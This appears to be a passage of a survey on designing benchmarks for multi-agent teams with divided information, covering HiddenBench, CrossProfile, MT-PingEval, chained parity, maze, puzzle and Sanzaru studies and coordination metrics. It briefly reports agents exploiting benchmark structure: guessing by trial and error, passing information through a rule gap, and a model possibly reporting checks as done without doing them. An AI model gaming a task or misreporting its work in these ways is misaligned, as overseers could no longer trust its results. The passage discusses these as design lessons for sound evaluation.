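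The first two private facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood. The other two mean that a fire has probably cut off the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, the correct answer. The team therefore has to make two inferences, each from two agents' facts. If it makes only one, a wrong option still looks better than North Hill.

The second wrong option also makes it harder for a cautious agent to answer correctly alone. Agent 2 might distrust the bridge as soon as it reads about the dam, without knowing how high the river is. But it would then probably choose East Town, which is also wrong.

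### From 200 candidates to 65 tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand, including this one, and adapted five from studies of human groups. A program produced the other 57. It asked GPT-4.1 to invent a scenario with at least three options, shared facts that favour a wrong one, and one private fact per agent. The prompt contains another version of the evacuation story, in which West City is the right answer, and tells GPT-4.1 to make three checks:

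- With the shared facts and any single private fact, the wrong option should still look best.
- With all the facts, only the correct option should remain.
- With any one private fact removed, the correct option should no longer be the only one possible.

GPT-4.1 might report these checks as done without doing them properly, so the program then tested each candidate. GPT-4.1 agents answered the question without discussion, in ten sessions where each agent had all the facts and ten where each had only one share. A candidate was kept if accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with one share. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed.

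The resulting tasks are small. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) counts 250 shared and 253 private facts across the 65 tasks, or about four of each per task. An agent could usually state its private information in one or two sentences, so message length can't explain much of the difficulty.

The 20% limit is below chance for most of the tasks. They have three options, so an agent with no useful facts would be right about a third of the time, and the task would fail the test. To get below 20%, the facts have to mislead the agent. That suits a hidden profile, but a designer of another kind of task shouldn't copy the number. The connector task, for example, would fail because an agent that guesses is right half the time.

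An average can also be low even though one agent is well informed. Li and colleagues usually measure the share of agents that answer correctly. If four agents each answer in ten sessions and eight of the 40 answers are correct, all eight could come from the same agent, which would then have solved the task alone in eight of the ten sessions. Applying the limit to each agent's share of correct answers would be safer. Li and colleagues' formal definition has a similar gap. They write that no agent can find the answer alone, but the definition requires only that at least one agent be wrong before the discussion.

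The program also never runs the third check, which removes a private fact. A team may therefore be able to solve some of the 57 tasks even if one agent never shares its private fact. The check would add one condition per team member, in which a single agent receives everything except that member's private fact.

The selection also did not include a test with no facts, but Imel and colleagues later ran one by giving models only the description and the options. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 35.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 36.4%, and in a separate run the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 35.9%. Chance is 32.6%, because 59 tasks have three options and six have four. All three models scored close to chance, so HiddenBench's answers are hard to guess without the facts.

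He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, built SplitBench, a larger set of tasks in the same format. Qwen3.8-27B wrote and tested 1,500 candidates. The team dropped a task if agents could solve it without pooling facts, if agents with all the facts disagreed, or if the shared facts alone didn't lead agents to the intended wrong option, which left 697 tasks. The last rule directly requires that the shared facts mislead agents, whereas HiddenBench relies on low accuracy as evidence that they do.

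### How people and 15 models scored

Li and colleagues checked the design on people by recruiting 96 participants online to do the three handwritten tasks in groups of four. Each person chose an option, took part in a 15-minute group chat and chose again. Participants earned a dollar for a correct final choice, plus another dollar if the whole group was right. GPT-4.1 agents did the same tasks.

| Share choosing correctly | People | GPT-4.1 |
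|---|---|---|
| One share, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| One share, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The shared facts misled both people and models, and discussion helped both. After discussion, people were still 22 percentage points short of people who had all the facts, and GPT-4.1 was 50 points short.

This check is better evidence for the structure of the tasks than for their clarity. Four in ten people who had read all the facts still chose the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.3% with all the facts, so it must have scored below 80%, the minimum Li and colleagues set for the generated tasks, on at least one of the three handwritten tasks. People never tried the 57 generated tasks, which make up 88% of the benchmark.

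The benchmark-wide scores mentioned earlier, 30.1% for teams and 80.7% for single agents with all the facts, are averages over 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task.

Team accuracy after discussion varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Pro teams did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash teams reached 55.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite teams 39.4%, while the accuracy of GPT-5-Nano teams fell by 0.4 points after discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between a single agent with all the facts and a team, at 75 points. Since no model scored above 98.1% with all the facts, its teams can't have scored above about 23%. A model that solves the problem well alone may therefore still do poorly in a team.

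The lowest-scoring model got only 43.5% with all the facts, so the tasks don't meet the first condition for that model. Whether a task is solvable with all the facts depends on the model, so a benchmark needs a full-information baseline for every model it tests, as HiddenBench has. Changing the number of agents and the length of the discussion left a large gap, but some changes to how the agents share facts nearly closed it.

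All 15 models are now old. He et al. tested Qwen3.8-27B on the same tasks in a two-round debate, and its teams reached 68.8%, against 94.2% for a single agent with all the facts and a similar computing budget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, did much worse in experiments by Imel et al. The agents' majority vote was right in 24.6% of discussions, although the model scored 89.7% when it had all the facts. The two studies also used different discussion rules, so the models were not the only difference between them.

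### What follows from selecting tasks with GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 wrote the generated tasks, selected which ones to keep, and was then one of the 15 models tested on them. The effect is clearest in the scores before discussion, when each agent had only its own share of the information. These scores ranged from 8.2% to 21.7% across models. GPT-4.1 had the lowest, 8.2%, which is the weighted average of the scores Li and colleagues list separately for the seven three-agent tasks and the 58 four-agent tasks. This is what one would expect if tasks were kept because they misled GPT-4.1. Other models were somewhat harder to mislead, but even the best scored well below chance, so the tasks misled all of them.

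Selection probably also raises GPT-4.1's score when it has all the facts, because the filter removed tasks that it couldn't solve. If the team score stays the same, this widens the gap between the two scores, so GPT-4.1's gap is not quite comparable with those of models that weren't used to select tasks.

The effect on team scores is harder to predict, because the filter didn't take discussions into account. With the same weighting, GPT-4.1's teams score about 34%, slightly above the average of 30.1%, so the selection doesn't seem to have made their scores unusually low.

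Using GPT-4.1 as the filter may have affected the rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that when a model filtered the easier items out of a question set, the ranking of the tested models depended on which model did the filtering. The filtered set could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. Several of the 15 models are OpenAI's, so the choice of an OpenAI model as the filter might explain part of Gemini's lead over them. But the comparison is loose, because HiddenBench keeps a task only if GPT-4.1 fails it with some of the facts and solves it with all of them. Repeating the selection with a Gemini model would show whether the rankings depend on the filter.

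The answer keys are another possible weakness, since GPT-4.1 both wrote and confirmed them. If it made the same mistake both times, a better model's correct answer would be marked wrong. This can't have happened often, because Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the keys 98.1% of the time. In SplitBench, the consensus of agents with all the facts matched the key on 98.6% of the tasks, leaving about ten with disputed answers.

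He and colleagues chose the questions for another of their sets based on how one 27-billion-parameter model behaved, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the results apply to other models. A designer can reduce the problem by filtering with several models from different developers, or by leaving the filtering model out of the comparison.

### Private facts that are nearly always the useful ones

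The main criticism of HiddenBench concerns which facts are private, and it applies whichever model does the filtering. Imel and colleagues showed this by scripting the agents to state all their facts instead of letting them control the discussion. They made notes from the transcript and gave them to a separate run of the same model, which chose an option using only the notes and the task description. They then varied what the notes contained.

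| Notes given to the deciding model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts only | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| All facts | about 70% | about 62% |
| Nothing | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| Shared facts only | 5.6% | 4.6% |

Both models did better without the shared facts than with them. With only the shared facts, they did far worse than with no facts at all. So in HiddenBench, facts known to only one agent are almost always useful, and the shared facts are usually misleading.

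A system can exploit this without weighing any evidence. When Imel and colleagues limited the notes to about 60% of their full length and filled them with the facts stated by the fewest agents, accuracy was about 88% for both models. With randomly chosen facts, it was 42–43%. With an ordinary written summary, which tries to keep all the evidence, it was 51% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. If HiddenBench were the only test, keeping the rarest facts would look like an excellent rule for agent teams.

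HiddenBench's generator has to make every private fact necessary, so that every agent has something to contribute. This rule is sensible, but it excludes private facts that are irrelevant or misleading. In a real team, information that only one member has is often trivial, and sometimes it favours the wrong option.

If anything, the correlation makes the tasks easier for a team that shares its information, so this criticism doesn't explain why most teams failed. It applies to high scores, because a team could reach one by trusting any new information.

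### CrossProfile

Imel and colleagues built CrossProfile to separate a fact's rarity from its usefulness. Each of its 60 templates describes a decision with four agents, three options and twelve facts. Five facts support the correct option, three are true but favour a competing option, and four are irrelevant to the stated criteria.

In one template, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier based on price, electrical safety and speed of repair, all weighted equally. Each relevant fact raises or lowers a supplier's score by one point.

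| Fact | Role | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrava passed every leakage test in the last audit | Supporting | Ostrava +1 |
| Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours | Supporting | Ostrava +1 |
| Ostrava's price is about 8% below the other bids | Supporting | Ostrava +1 |
| Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair calls | Supporting | Hallum −1 |
| Hallum raised its invoices by 11% after the first year | Supporting | Hallum −1 |
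| Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection | Misleading | Hallum +1 |
| Hallum's engineers reached 90% of repair calls within two hours | Misleading | Hallum +1 |
| Ostrava failed a leakage test on one batch of scanners | Misleading | Ostrava −1 |
| Four others, such as criticism of Ostrava's logo | Irrelevant | 0 |

Ostrava ends with 2 points, and Hallum and the third supplier, Brightline, end with 0. A program checks that every template has a single best option, that the supporting facts alone lead to it, and that the misleading facts alone lead to the competitor.

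Every version of a template contains the same facts in the same words, and the versions differ only in which agents hold which facts. Each of the three groups of facts is either shared by all four agents or divided among them as private facts, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of every template and 480 tasks altogether. The content of the facts therefore can't explain a difference in accuracy between two versions of the same template.

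In the classic hidden profile, the supporting facts are private and the misleading ones are shared. Hallum leads Ostrava by 3 points on the three misleading facts alone. Each supporting fact cuts that lead by one point, so an agent that holds one or two of the five still prefers Hallum, while the team, with all five, should prefer Ostrava by 2 points.

If the supporting facts are shared, however, every agent has all five from the start and could answer alone. Half of CrossProfile therefore fails the second condition for a valid split. This doesn't matter for its purpose, which is to test how a model uses facts already stated in a discussion. A benchmark for pooling could use such versions as controls, to test whether one agent's misleading private fact can lead a team to abandon the right answer.

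Imel and colleagues again scripted the discussions and filled notes to a fixed limit. These are the results for the four versions in which the irrelevant facts are private, with Qwen2.5-7B's score first and Llama-3.1-8B's second.

| Supporting facts | Misleading facts | Rarest facts kept | Random facts kept | All facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Shared | 96.7 / 97.2% | 53.9 / 62.2% | 54.4 / 55.6% |
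| Private | Private | 68.9 / 73.3% | 69.4 / 62.2% | 70.0 / 75.0% |
| Shared | Shared | 58.3 / 53.3% | 62.2 / 59.4% | 75.0 / 75.6% |
| Shared | Private | 22.2 / 18.3% | 76.1 / 72.2% | 91.1 / 85.0% |

Keeping the rarest facts works almost perfectly in the classic hidden profile, but does worse than guessing when the misleading facts are the private ones. Across all eight versions, it is no better than keeping random facts (64.0% against 64.5% for Qwen, 63.0% against 63.4% for Llama). Results for two newer DeepSeek models depend in the same way on who holds the misleading facts, so the effect isn't limited to small, old models.

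Keeping the facts that concern the stated criteria does better on average, at 72.6% for Qwen and 74.6% for Llama. But misleading facts also concern the criteria, and in the classic hidden profile this rule scores 20 to 22 points below keeping the rarest facts. Its score does not improve when the researchers specify exactly which facts are relevant.

The balance of the remaining facts is the best predictor of the answer. Qwen was right 13.5% of the time when the correct option was 2 points behind in the notes, 76.0% when it was 2 points ahead, and 96.2% when it was 4 or more points ahead. Llama's figures are almost the same. Once Imel and colleagues accounted for this balance, the rule used to choose the facts made no detectable difference.

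The deciding model in CrossProfile reads that the criteria have equal weight, but not that each fact counts for one point. A reader could reasonably give Ostrava's failed leakage test more weight than the rise in Hallum's invoices, which may partly explain why accuracy with all the facts averages only about 73%. Qwen also scored 42.2% with no facts, where chance is 33.3%, so the descriptions or names of the options seem to reveal a few answers. Llama scored 30.6% and shows no sign of this.

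### The extra weight of facts with many names attached

The notes in the last column of the CrossProfile table contain the same twelve facts in every version, but accuracy ranges from about 55% to about 90%. The versions differ in the order of the facts and the tags in front of them. Each tag lists the agents who stated the fact, so a shared fact has four names and a private fact has one.

To test whether the tags matter, Imel and colleagues removed them and kept the order of the lines. In the classic hidden profile, accuracy rose by 14.4 points for Qwen, 13.3 for Llama and 24.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (from 72.8% to 97.2%). Moving the same tags to randomly chosen facts also raised accuracy, by 12.8 points for both Qwen and Llama. The models had been giving extra weight to facts tagged with many names, which were the misleading facts in the classic hidden profile.

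The tags help when the widely held facts are the useful ones. When the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones were private, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. Even without tags, Qwen and Llama were about 7 points more accurate when the supporting facts were shared than when they were private, so the tags don't explain the whole difference.

Imel and colleagues call this a form of social proof and point out that four names add no evidence here, because the benchmark gave the same fact to all four agents. But the deciding model is told only that a tag lists the participants who stated the fact. If four people had each checked a supplier's safety record, their agreement would be a good reason to believe them. A designer who wants to count this as an error should tell the agents that the shared facts all came from the same source.

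## Setting the rules of communication

Once each agent has its facts, the designer must write the protocol, which is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, in what form and when.

| Choice | Makes easier | Makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Free text instead of a fixed format | Explaining, and sending facts the designer didn't foresee | Checking what a message contained, and finding the important part |
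| Direct messages instead of broadcasts | Testing whether agents know whom to contact | Keeping track of who knows what |
| Speaking in turn instead of all at once | Building on the previous message | Separating a team's ability from the luck of who speaks first |
| More rounds | Follow-up questions and corrections | Telling real exchange from repeated guessing |
| A small message budget | Testing whether agents can pick out what matters | Telling a bad choice of facts from a lack of space |
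| Telling agents that their information differs | Asking and sharing | Testing whether agents would notice by themselves |

A designer who compares two conditions should keep the communication rules the same in both. In TeamGym, Park and colleagues gave teams with bare facts and teams with long documents the same communication structure and resource budgets.

### More rounds, and a hint that information differs

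*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better with more turns when the total amount they can write is fixed. Two players had 128 tokens each, spread over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, so in the 16-turn version they could write only 16 tokens per turn. A good team should never do worse with more turns, because players can always split the messages of a two-turn conversation into smaller pieces.

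Allowing more turns mostly left scores flat or lowered them. In games where one player describes a picture and the other picks it out of a set, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped too early. With 16 turns available, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average in the photo version. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

Scores clearly rose in only one game, where the players look for the one person on both their lists. But a simple program that names a random person each turn improved in much the same way, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with hidden reasoning. Much of the gain came from having more guesses. A designer should therefore set the number of rounds and the total message budget separately, and check how well guessing alone would do.

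Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds on HiddenBench's three handwritten tasks. GPT-4.1 teams scored 10.8% with 5 rounds, 20.0% with 10, 23.3% with 15 and 13.3% with 20. The standard errors range from 3 to 10 points, so the drop at 20 rounds could be noise.

Accuracy depended more on what the agents knew about each other. HiddenBench's standard prompt doesn't mention that agents hold different facts. Telling them so raised accuracy to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything they had raised it to 46.7%. Single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%. Both hints make the task easier, but they also change what it measures, because agents no longer have to realise that others might know something they don't.

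Li and colleagues also replaced free discussion with a fixed procedure. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Then each agent sums up the evidence and votes. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

The starting scores are oddly low, since all three models did much better on the full benchmark, and 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample from it. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, though still large. The procedure also suits HiddenBench particularly well, because each agent usually has only one private fact to state.

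### Exchanging actions or probabilities

A protocol can also make a task impossible if its message format doesn't preserve the information the joint answer needs. Chu and Shen use the term sufficiency for a format's ability to preserve this information. A designer can sometimes check for sufficiency with arithmetic before running any agents.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give a clear example. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to choose between action 1 and action 0. The right choice depends on a series of hidden bits, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the first, third, fifth and so on, and Bob sees the rest. The task is called chained parity because each bit matters only through its product with all the bits before it:

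$$S_1 = b_1, \quad S_2 = b_1 b_2, \quad S_3 = b_1 b_2 b_3, \quad \dots$$

With three bits and the weights that Shi and colleagues use, the probability that action 1 is correct is

$$p^* = 0.5 + 0.20\,S_1 + 0.15\,S_2 + 0.10\,S_3.$$

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then $S_1$ is +1 and the other two products are −1, so $p^*$ is 0.45. This makes action 0 slightly better, but neither agent can work this out alone.

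First, let the agents exchange exact probabilities.

1. Alice knows $b_1$ and $b_3$. But $S_2$ and $S_3$ both depend on Bob's bit, so from Alice's side they average out to zero. Alice sends 0.70.
2. Bob can tell from 0.70 that $S_1$ is +1, since otherwise the message would have been 0.30. Multiplying by $b_2$ gives an $S_2$ of −1. Bob doesn't know $b_3$, so $S_3$ averages out, and Bob sends 0.55.
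3. Alice knows that Bob would have sent 0.85 if $b_2$ had been +1, so it must be −1. Alice can now compute $S_3$ and arrives at 0.45, the right answer.

Each message adds one product to the sum. This works for any number of bits, as long as different histories lead to different probabilities, so that each probability identifies the full history before it.

If the agents can send only the action they prefer, Alice first sends "1", because her estimate is 0.70. Bob infers that $b_1$ is +1 and gets 0.55, so he also sends "1". He would have sent "1" with the other bit too, because his estimate would have been 0.85. Alice therefore learns nothing from his reply, stays at 0.70 and repeats "1", and more rounds would not help. Whenever the first weight is larger than the second, Bob's bit cannot reverse Alice's first choice, so the agents share only Alice's bit.

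The table shows all the cases in which $b_1$ is +1. The cases with −1 are mirror images.

| $b_2$ | $b_3$ | $p^*$ | Best action | Choice after exchanging actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The agents choose the worse action in one case out of four. The two actions are almost equally good in that case, so the error lowers their accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the table, they are right 70% of the time, and with exact probabilities they would be right 72.5% of the time.

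A one-bit message is long enough, because if Bob sent $b_2$ itself, Alice would know everything by the third round. The problem is that the protocol requires the bit to mean "the action I prefer".

Nor are probabilities always enough, as the connector task showed. Chained parity avoids that problem because every new bit shifts the speaker's estimate.

### What happens when the probabilities are off

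The procedure above relies on exact numbers. Suppose Bob is swayed by Alice's confidence and sends 0.74 instead of 0.55 (and would send 0.98 instead of 0.85). Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so she reads 0.74 as 0.85, the nearer of the two. She therefore gets $b_2$ wrong, and the final estimate becomes 0.95 instead of 0.45.

This can be repaired, because 0.74 and 0.98 are still different messages. Someone with a record of past conversations and their correct answers could learn that 0.74, when it follows 0.70, really means 0.55. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen. For example, action 1 should be correct in 70% of the cases where an agent says 70%. Shi and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, in which the match must also hold within each group of cases where the other agent had just sent the same forecast.

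One test used a maze task adapted from an earlier benchmark. Each maze has 36 cells and one correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each agent sees a random half of the cells, and together the agents see all of them. Before every move, they exchange messages for four rounds, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

Results from small neural networks trained for the task fit the theory well. Success rose from round to round when the networks exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged actions. Deliberately distorting the probabilities made performance collapse, and calibration recovered nearly all of the loss.

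The results with language models were less clear. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did about the same or worse when they stated probabilities instead of naming a move, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to train a small network that corrects the stated probabilities. After four rounds, the corrections at least doubled every model's success rate.

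Much of that gain may have little to do with communication. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was somewhat better after several rounds, so it seems to have learned more than to favour down and right. Also applying the crude rule to the exchanged actions would give a fairer comparison between the two kinds of message.

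A method that takes more compute is to ask the model the same question ten times and send the share of answers that chose each move. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as calibration did, but it didn't help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers agreed with each other more often than they were right.

The most surprising result is that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes with free text, where each agent received its partner's whole response, including the reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% when it sees the full map. The format was sufficient, since an agent could have copied its 18 visible cells into the message, but the agents failed to use it. The scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the path has at least ten moves and a team that gets each move right 70% of the time, independently, would finish at most 3% of the mazes.

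### Asking, telling and trial and error

The maze experiments restrict what a message may contain. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead vary whether agents may ask for information, share it, do both or do neither.

The task is a logic puzzle in which two agents have to put four to six objects into the correct corner bins on a table. Each agent holds some of the clues, such as "the bear and the car belong in the same row", and can reach only two of the four corners, so the agents often have to pass objects to each other. On its turn, an agent can move an object, tell its partner one clue, ask about one object or do nothing. Agents that may only ask can still answer their partner's questions.

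The researchers trained several small models on example games for each set of rules and tested them on 300 new games. They also added a checker. At each turn, the model proposes four actions, and the checker selects the first that is physically possible, doesn't repeat known information and fits the agent's clues. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, their strongest model when agents could both ask and tell.

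| Permitted messages | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Tell only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither, and no written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% |

Asking for information worked better than volunteering it. When agents could only volunteer clues, 79% of the clues they sent were ones that they or their partner had already shared. This repetition almost disappeared when agents could share clues only if asked. To volunteer something useful, an agent has to work out what its partner lacks, whereas an agent that asks only has to know what it lacks itself.

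But the best team in the table never communicated. The game rejects an object placed in the wrong corner and lets the agents continue, so they can try one corner after another. The example games for silent teams included this kind of guessing, and the Llama models learned it well when they didn't write out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B did not, and scored 34.7% under the same conditions. A designer who wants to test communication has to penalize wrong actions, because otherwise agents can find the missing facts by guessing, without communicating.

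Human partners found a silent agent more confusing than one that could ask for and share information, even though their teams won about as often with either. In 360 games with 30 participants, teams won 91.1% of the time with the silent agent and 92.2% with the communicating one, in about the same number of steps. The silent agent made almost twice as many rejected placements (3.64 per game against 1.92).

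Most of the checker's benefit comes from logic, although Peng and colleagues describe it as using feedback from the environment. Checking only whether moves were physically possible raised the ask-and-tell score from 58.7% to 65.7%, and checking only for pointless messages raised it to 65.0%. The full checker, which reached 89.3%, also combines clues to deduce where objects belong, so it solves part of the puzzle for the agent. It would need new code for any other kind of task.

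With the checker on, a tell-only agent paired with an ask-only agent won 41.0% of games, far fewer than two tell-only agents or two ask-only agents won together. The ask-only agent could share its clues only when answering a question, and the tell-only agent could not ask one.

### Three agents who cannot hear, speak or see

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) goes further by giving each agent a different means of communicating. The benchmark adapts a party game about defusing a bomb. The agent called Deaf sees the bomb but hears nothing. Mute has the manual but can communicate only through gestures. Blind can cut the wires but can't see colours or gestures.

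In a simple puzzle, the bomb has a green light and three wires: yellow, green and red. The manual says that a green light means cutting the red wire. To solve it,

1. Deaf says aloud that the light is green, and Mute hears it.
2. Mute looks up green in the manual and has to convey "red" to Deaf with gestures.
3. Deaf sees that the red wire is the third one and tells Blind to cut wire 3.

The second step is the hard one, because the gestures come from a set of 42 hand emoji with no agreed meaning and the team first has to invent a code. Blind can't explain the code to Deaf in words, because Deaf can't hear them.

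The agents speak in a fixed order, which the program draws at the start. Agents later in the order see a message in the same round, and the others see it in the next round. Each puzzle allows 8 to 24 rounds, but the agents don't know the limit. A wrong cut ends the game, so the agents can't try one wire after another as Peng's agents tried corners.

The benchmark has 120 puzzles in seven families. The table gives the average success rate of the seven tested models, and then GPT-5.6-Luna's score as a team and as a single agent that has the manual, sees everything and cuts the wires itself. The averages and Luna's single-agent scores by family are calculated from the published results.

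| Family | Added difficulty | Average of seven teams | Luna team | Luna alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 65% | 60% | 91% |
| Carving | A symbol that has no name | 45% | 44% | 100% |
| Flashing Light | The light changes every round | 26% | 11% | 100% |
| Flashback | Early rounds disappear from the agents' history | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Shuffle Wires | The wires change places after each cut | 71% | 81% | 93% |
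| Haystack | Many irrelevant parts | 45% | 30% | 100% |
| Bait | Text on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% | 33% | 100% |

In Flashing Light, the speaking order becomes part of the task. The light may change while an answer passes from Mute through Deaf to Blind, so the agents have to predict which action will be right when the cut happens. Luna never fails this task when it works alone and has nobody to wait for. Flashback, by contrast, is hard mainly because even a single agent often loses count of flashes it can no longer look up.

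Seven models played 216 games each. Gemini-3.8-Flash won 86% of its games, GLM-5.3-Flash 63%, GPT-5.6-Terra 55%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 49%, GPT-5.6-Luna 41%, Claude-Sonnet-5 29% and Qwen-3.8-Flash 20%. This is not a fair ranking, because the researchers turned off hidden reasoning for DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen to save money, and Qwen did much better in a separate run with hidden reasoning on. They also left out the most capable models available.

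Some of the lower scores are close to what guessing would achieve. The first variants of Carving and Flashing Light each have three wires and need one cut, so a random cut in the first round succeeds about a third of the time. The seven models averaged 35% on the Carving variant and 37% on the Flashing Light variant.

Luna solved 90% of the puzzles alone and 41% as a team. The bombs were the same, so the difference comes from the team setup, which both divides the information and restricts the channels. A third condition, in which three agents with divided information could all write to each other normally, would show how much each change contributes.

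### Why the Sanzaru teams lost

Li, An and Du looked for the decisive mistake in each of the 771 lost games, meaning the one that, if corrected, would have prevented the loss. About 60% of these mistakes were in communication, 25% in reasoning and 14% in execution.

Communication failed when a team never agreed on a code, had a code but misread a message, told a fact to the wrong teammate, or used a working code that took too many rounds. Reasoning failed when agents answered wrongly or too late for a changing bomb. Execution usually failed because an agent had the correct instruction but kept asking for confirmation. Communication failures caused about three quarters of the losses for Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen-3.8-Flash, mostly because the team had no shared code. They caused only 30% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which lost mainly through reasoning errors.

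Three copies of Claude Opus 5 each read every lost game and made these judgements, and any two of them agreed 86% of the time. A fourth copy settled the disagreements. A person checked nearly all of those cases but none of the unanimous ones, so nobody would have caught a mistake that all three copies made.

The prompts told every agent what its teammates could and couldn't perceive, but agents often acted as if they didn't know. In 67% of the lost games, an agent relied on an ability that a teammate lacked, for example by waiting for Mute to read the manual aloud. In 19%, an agent spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind. Agents also did this in 11% of the games that teams won, so this mistake is often harmless.

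The codes that teams invented differed a lot in how much a message could carry. The simplest had one gesture for yes and one for no, and Deaf asked about one wire per round, which was too slow for a bomb with five wires. Many teams used one gesture per wire. Three of the models sometimes used Morse code, and one Mute agent spelled out "green orange blue" in 50 gestures without prior agreement. Deaf recognised the pattern, and the team won in three rounds.

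Longer messages could also fail badly. Another Mute agent put a whole page of the manual into 21 gestures but explained what they meant only in its private reasoning. Deaf read the gestures as letters spelling "the" and spent the remaining rounds asking for more.

A Gemini team used a gap in the rules to pass information from Mute to Blind. Blind can't see gestures but receives a blank for each one, so Mute sent two gestures to mean wire 2. The models that classified the losses were told that nothing from Mute reaches Blind, which isn't quite true. Before relying on a restricted channel, a designer should check whether information can get through in other ways, including through the length and timing of messages.

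### Hints that did not help

The teams in the main results received three short hints, one of which was that a sign means nothing until somebody gives it a meaning. Li, An and Du also tested GPT-5.6-Luna without hints and with two versions of the hints that were more explicit.

| Hints | Success | Lost by a wrong action | Lost by running out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 62 | 66 |
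| General | 40.7% | 64 | 64 |
| More specific | 30.1% | 36 | 115 |
| Step-by-step procedure | 20.8% | 37 | 134 |

The more explicit hints made the teams more careful and much slower. In the most detailed version, everyone is told to wait until Deaf has announced a code, which uses up rounds on puzzles that may allow only eight.

That version also wrongly describes Blind as able only to speak, although Blind's own instructions allow it to gesture to both teammates. Gesturing is Blind's only way to reach Deaf, so an agent that followed the hint would have given up that channel. The experiment therefore doesn't show that detailed procedures are harmful in general, and on HiddenBench a fixed procedure helped a great deal. Procedures need testing like any other part of a benchmark, ideally across the full range of round limits.

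## Measuring teamwork separately from the difficulty of the task

A team that solves 54% of its tasks may be working well together on hard tasks or badly on easy ones, and some of its correct answers may be guesses. To separate these effects, a designer needs scores for the same tasks under other conditions.

| Condition | Who answers, and with what | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | A program with all the facts | The best possible result |
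| Full-information baseline | One agent with all the facts merged | Whether the model can solve the task |
| Side-by-side baseline | One agent with every share, still separate | Whether the model can combine the shares without a partner |
| Team | Several agents with one share each, exchanging messages | The result under test |
| Silent team | The same agents without messages | What they get right without sharing |
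| Chance | A random choice | What guessing achieves |

The side-by-side baseline is needed because two incomplete documents can be harder to use than one complete document, even for a single agent. Without it, that difficulty could be mistaken for poor teamwork. The silent team and chance also need separate scores, because in a hidden profile, agents that don't communicate do worse than guessing.

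### The coordination gap and the relative coordination cost

Let $s_{\text{full}}$ be the full-information baseline and $s_{\text{team}}$ the team's score on the same tasks. Then

$$\text{coordination gap} = s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{team}}, \qquad \text{relative coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{team}}}{s_{\text{full}}}.$$

Silo-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, uses the relative cost, which is the share of the single agent's success that the team loses. Suppose two models get these invented results on a test with four options per question.

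| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information baseline | 90% | 50% |
| Side-by-side baseline | 84% | 45% |
| Team | 54% | 30% |
| Silent team | 30% | 27% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

Model A has a coordination gap of 36 points and Model B a gap of 20, but both have a relative loss of 0.40. Model B's team is hardly better than guessing, which neither measure shows. Subtracting the chance score from each model's two scores raises the relative loss to 0.55 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B.

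Model A loses 6 of its 36 points when one agent reads the separate shares of the information, and the other 30 only when the agents have to work as a team.

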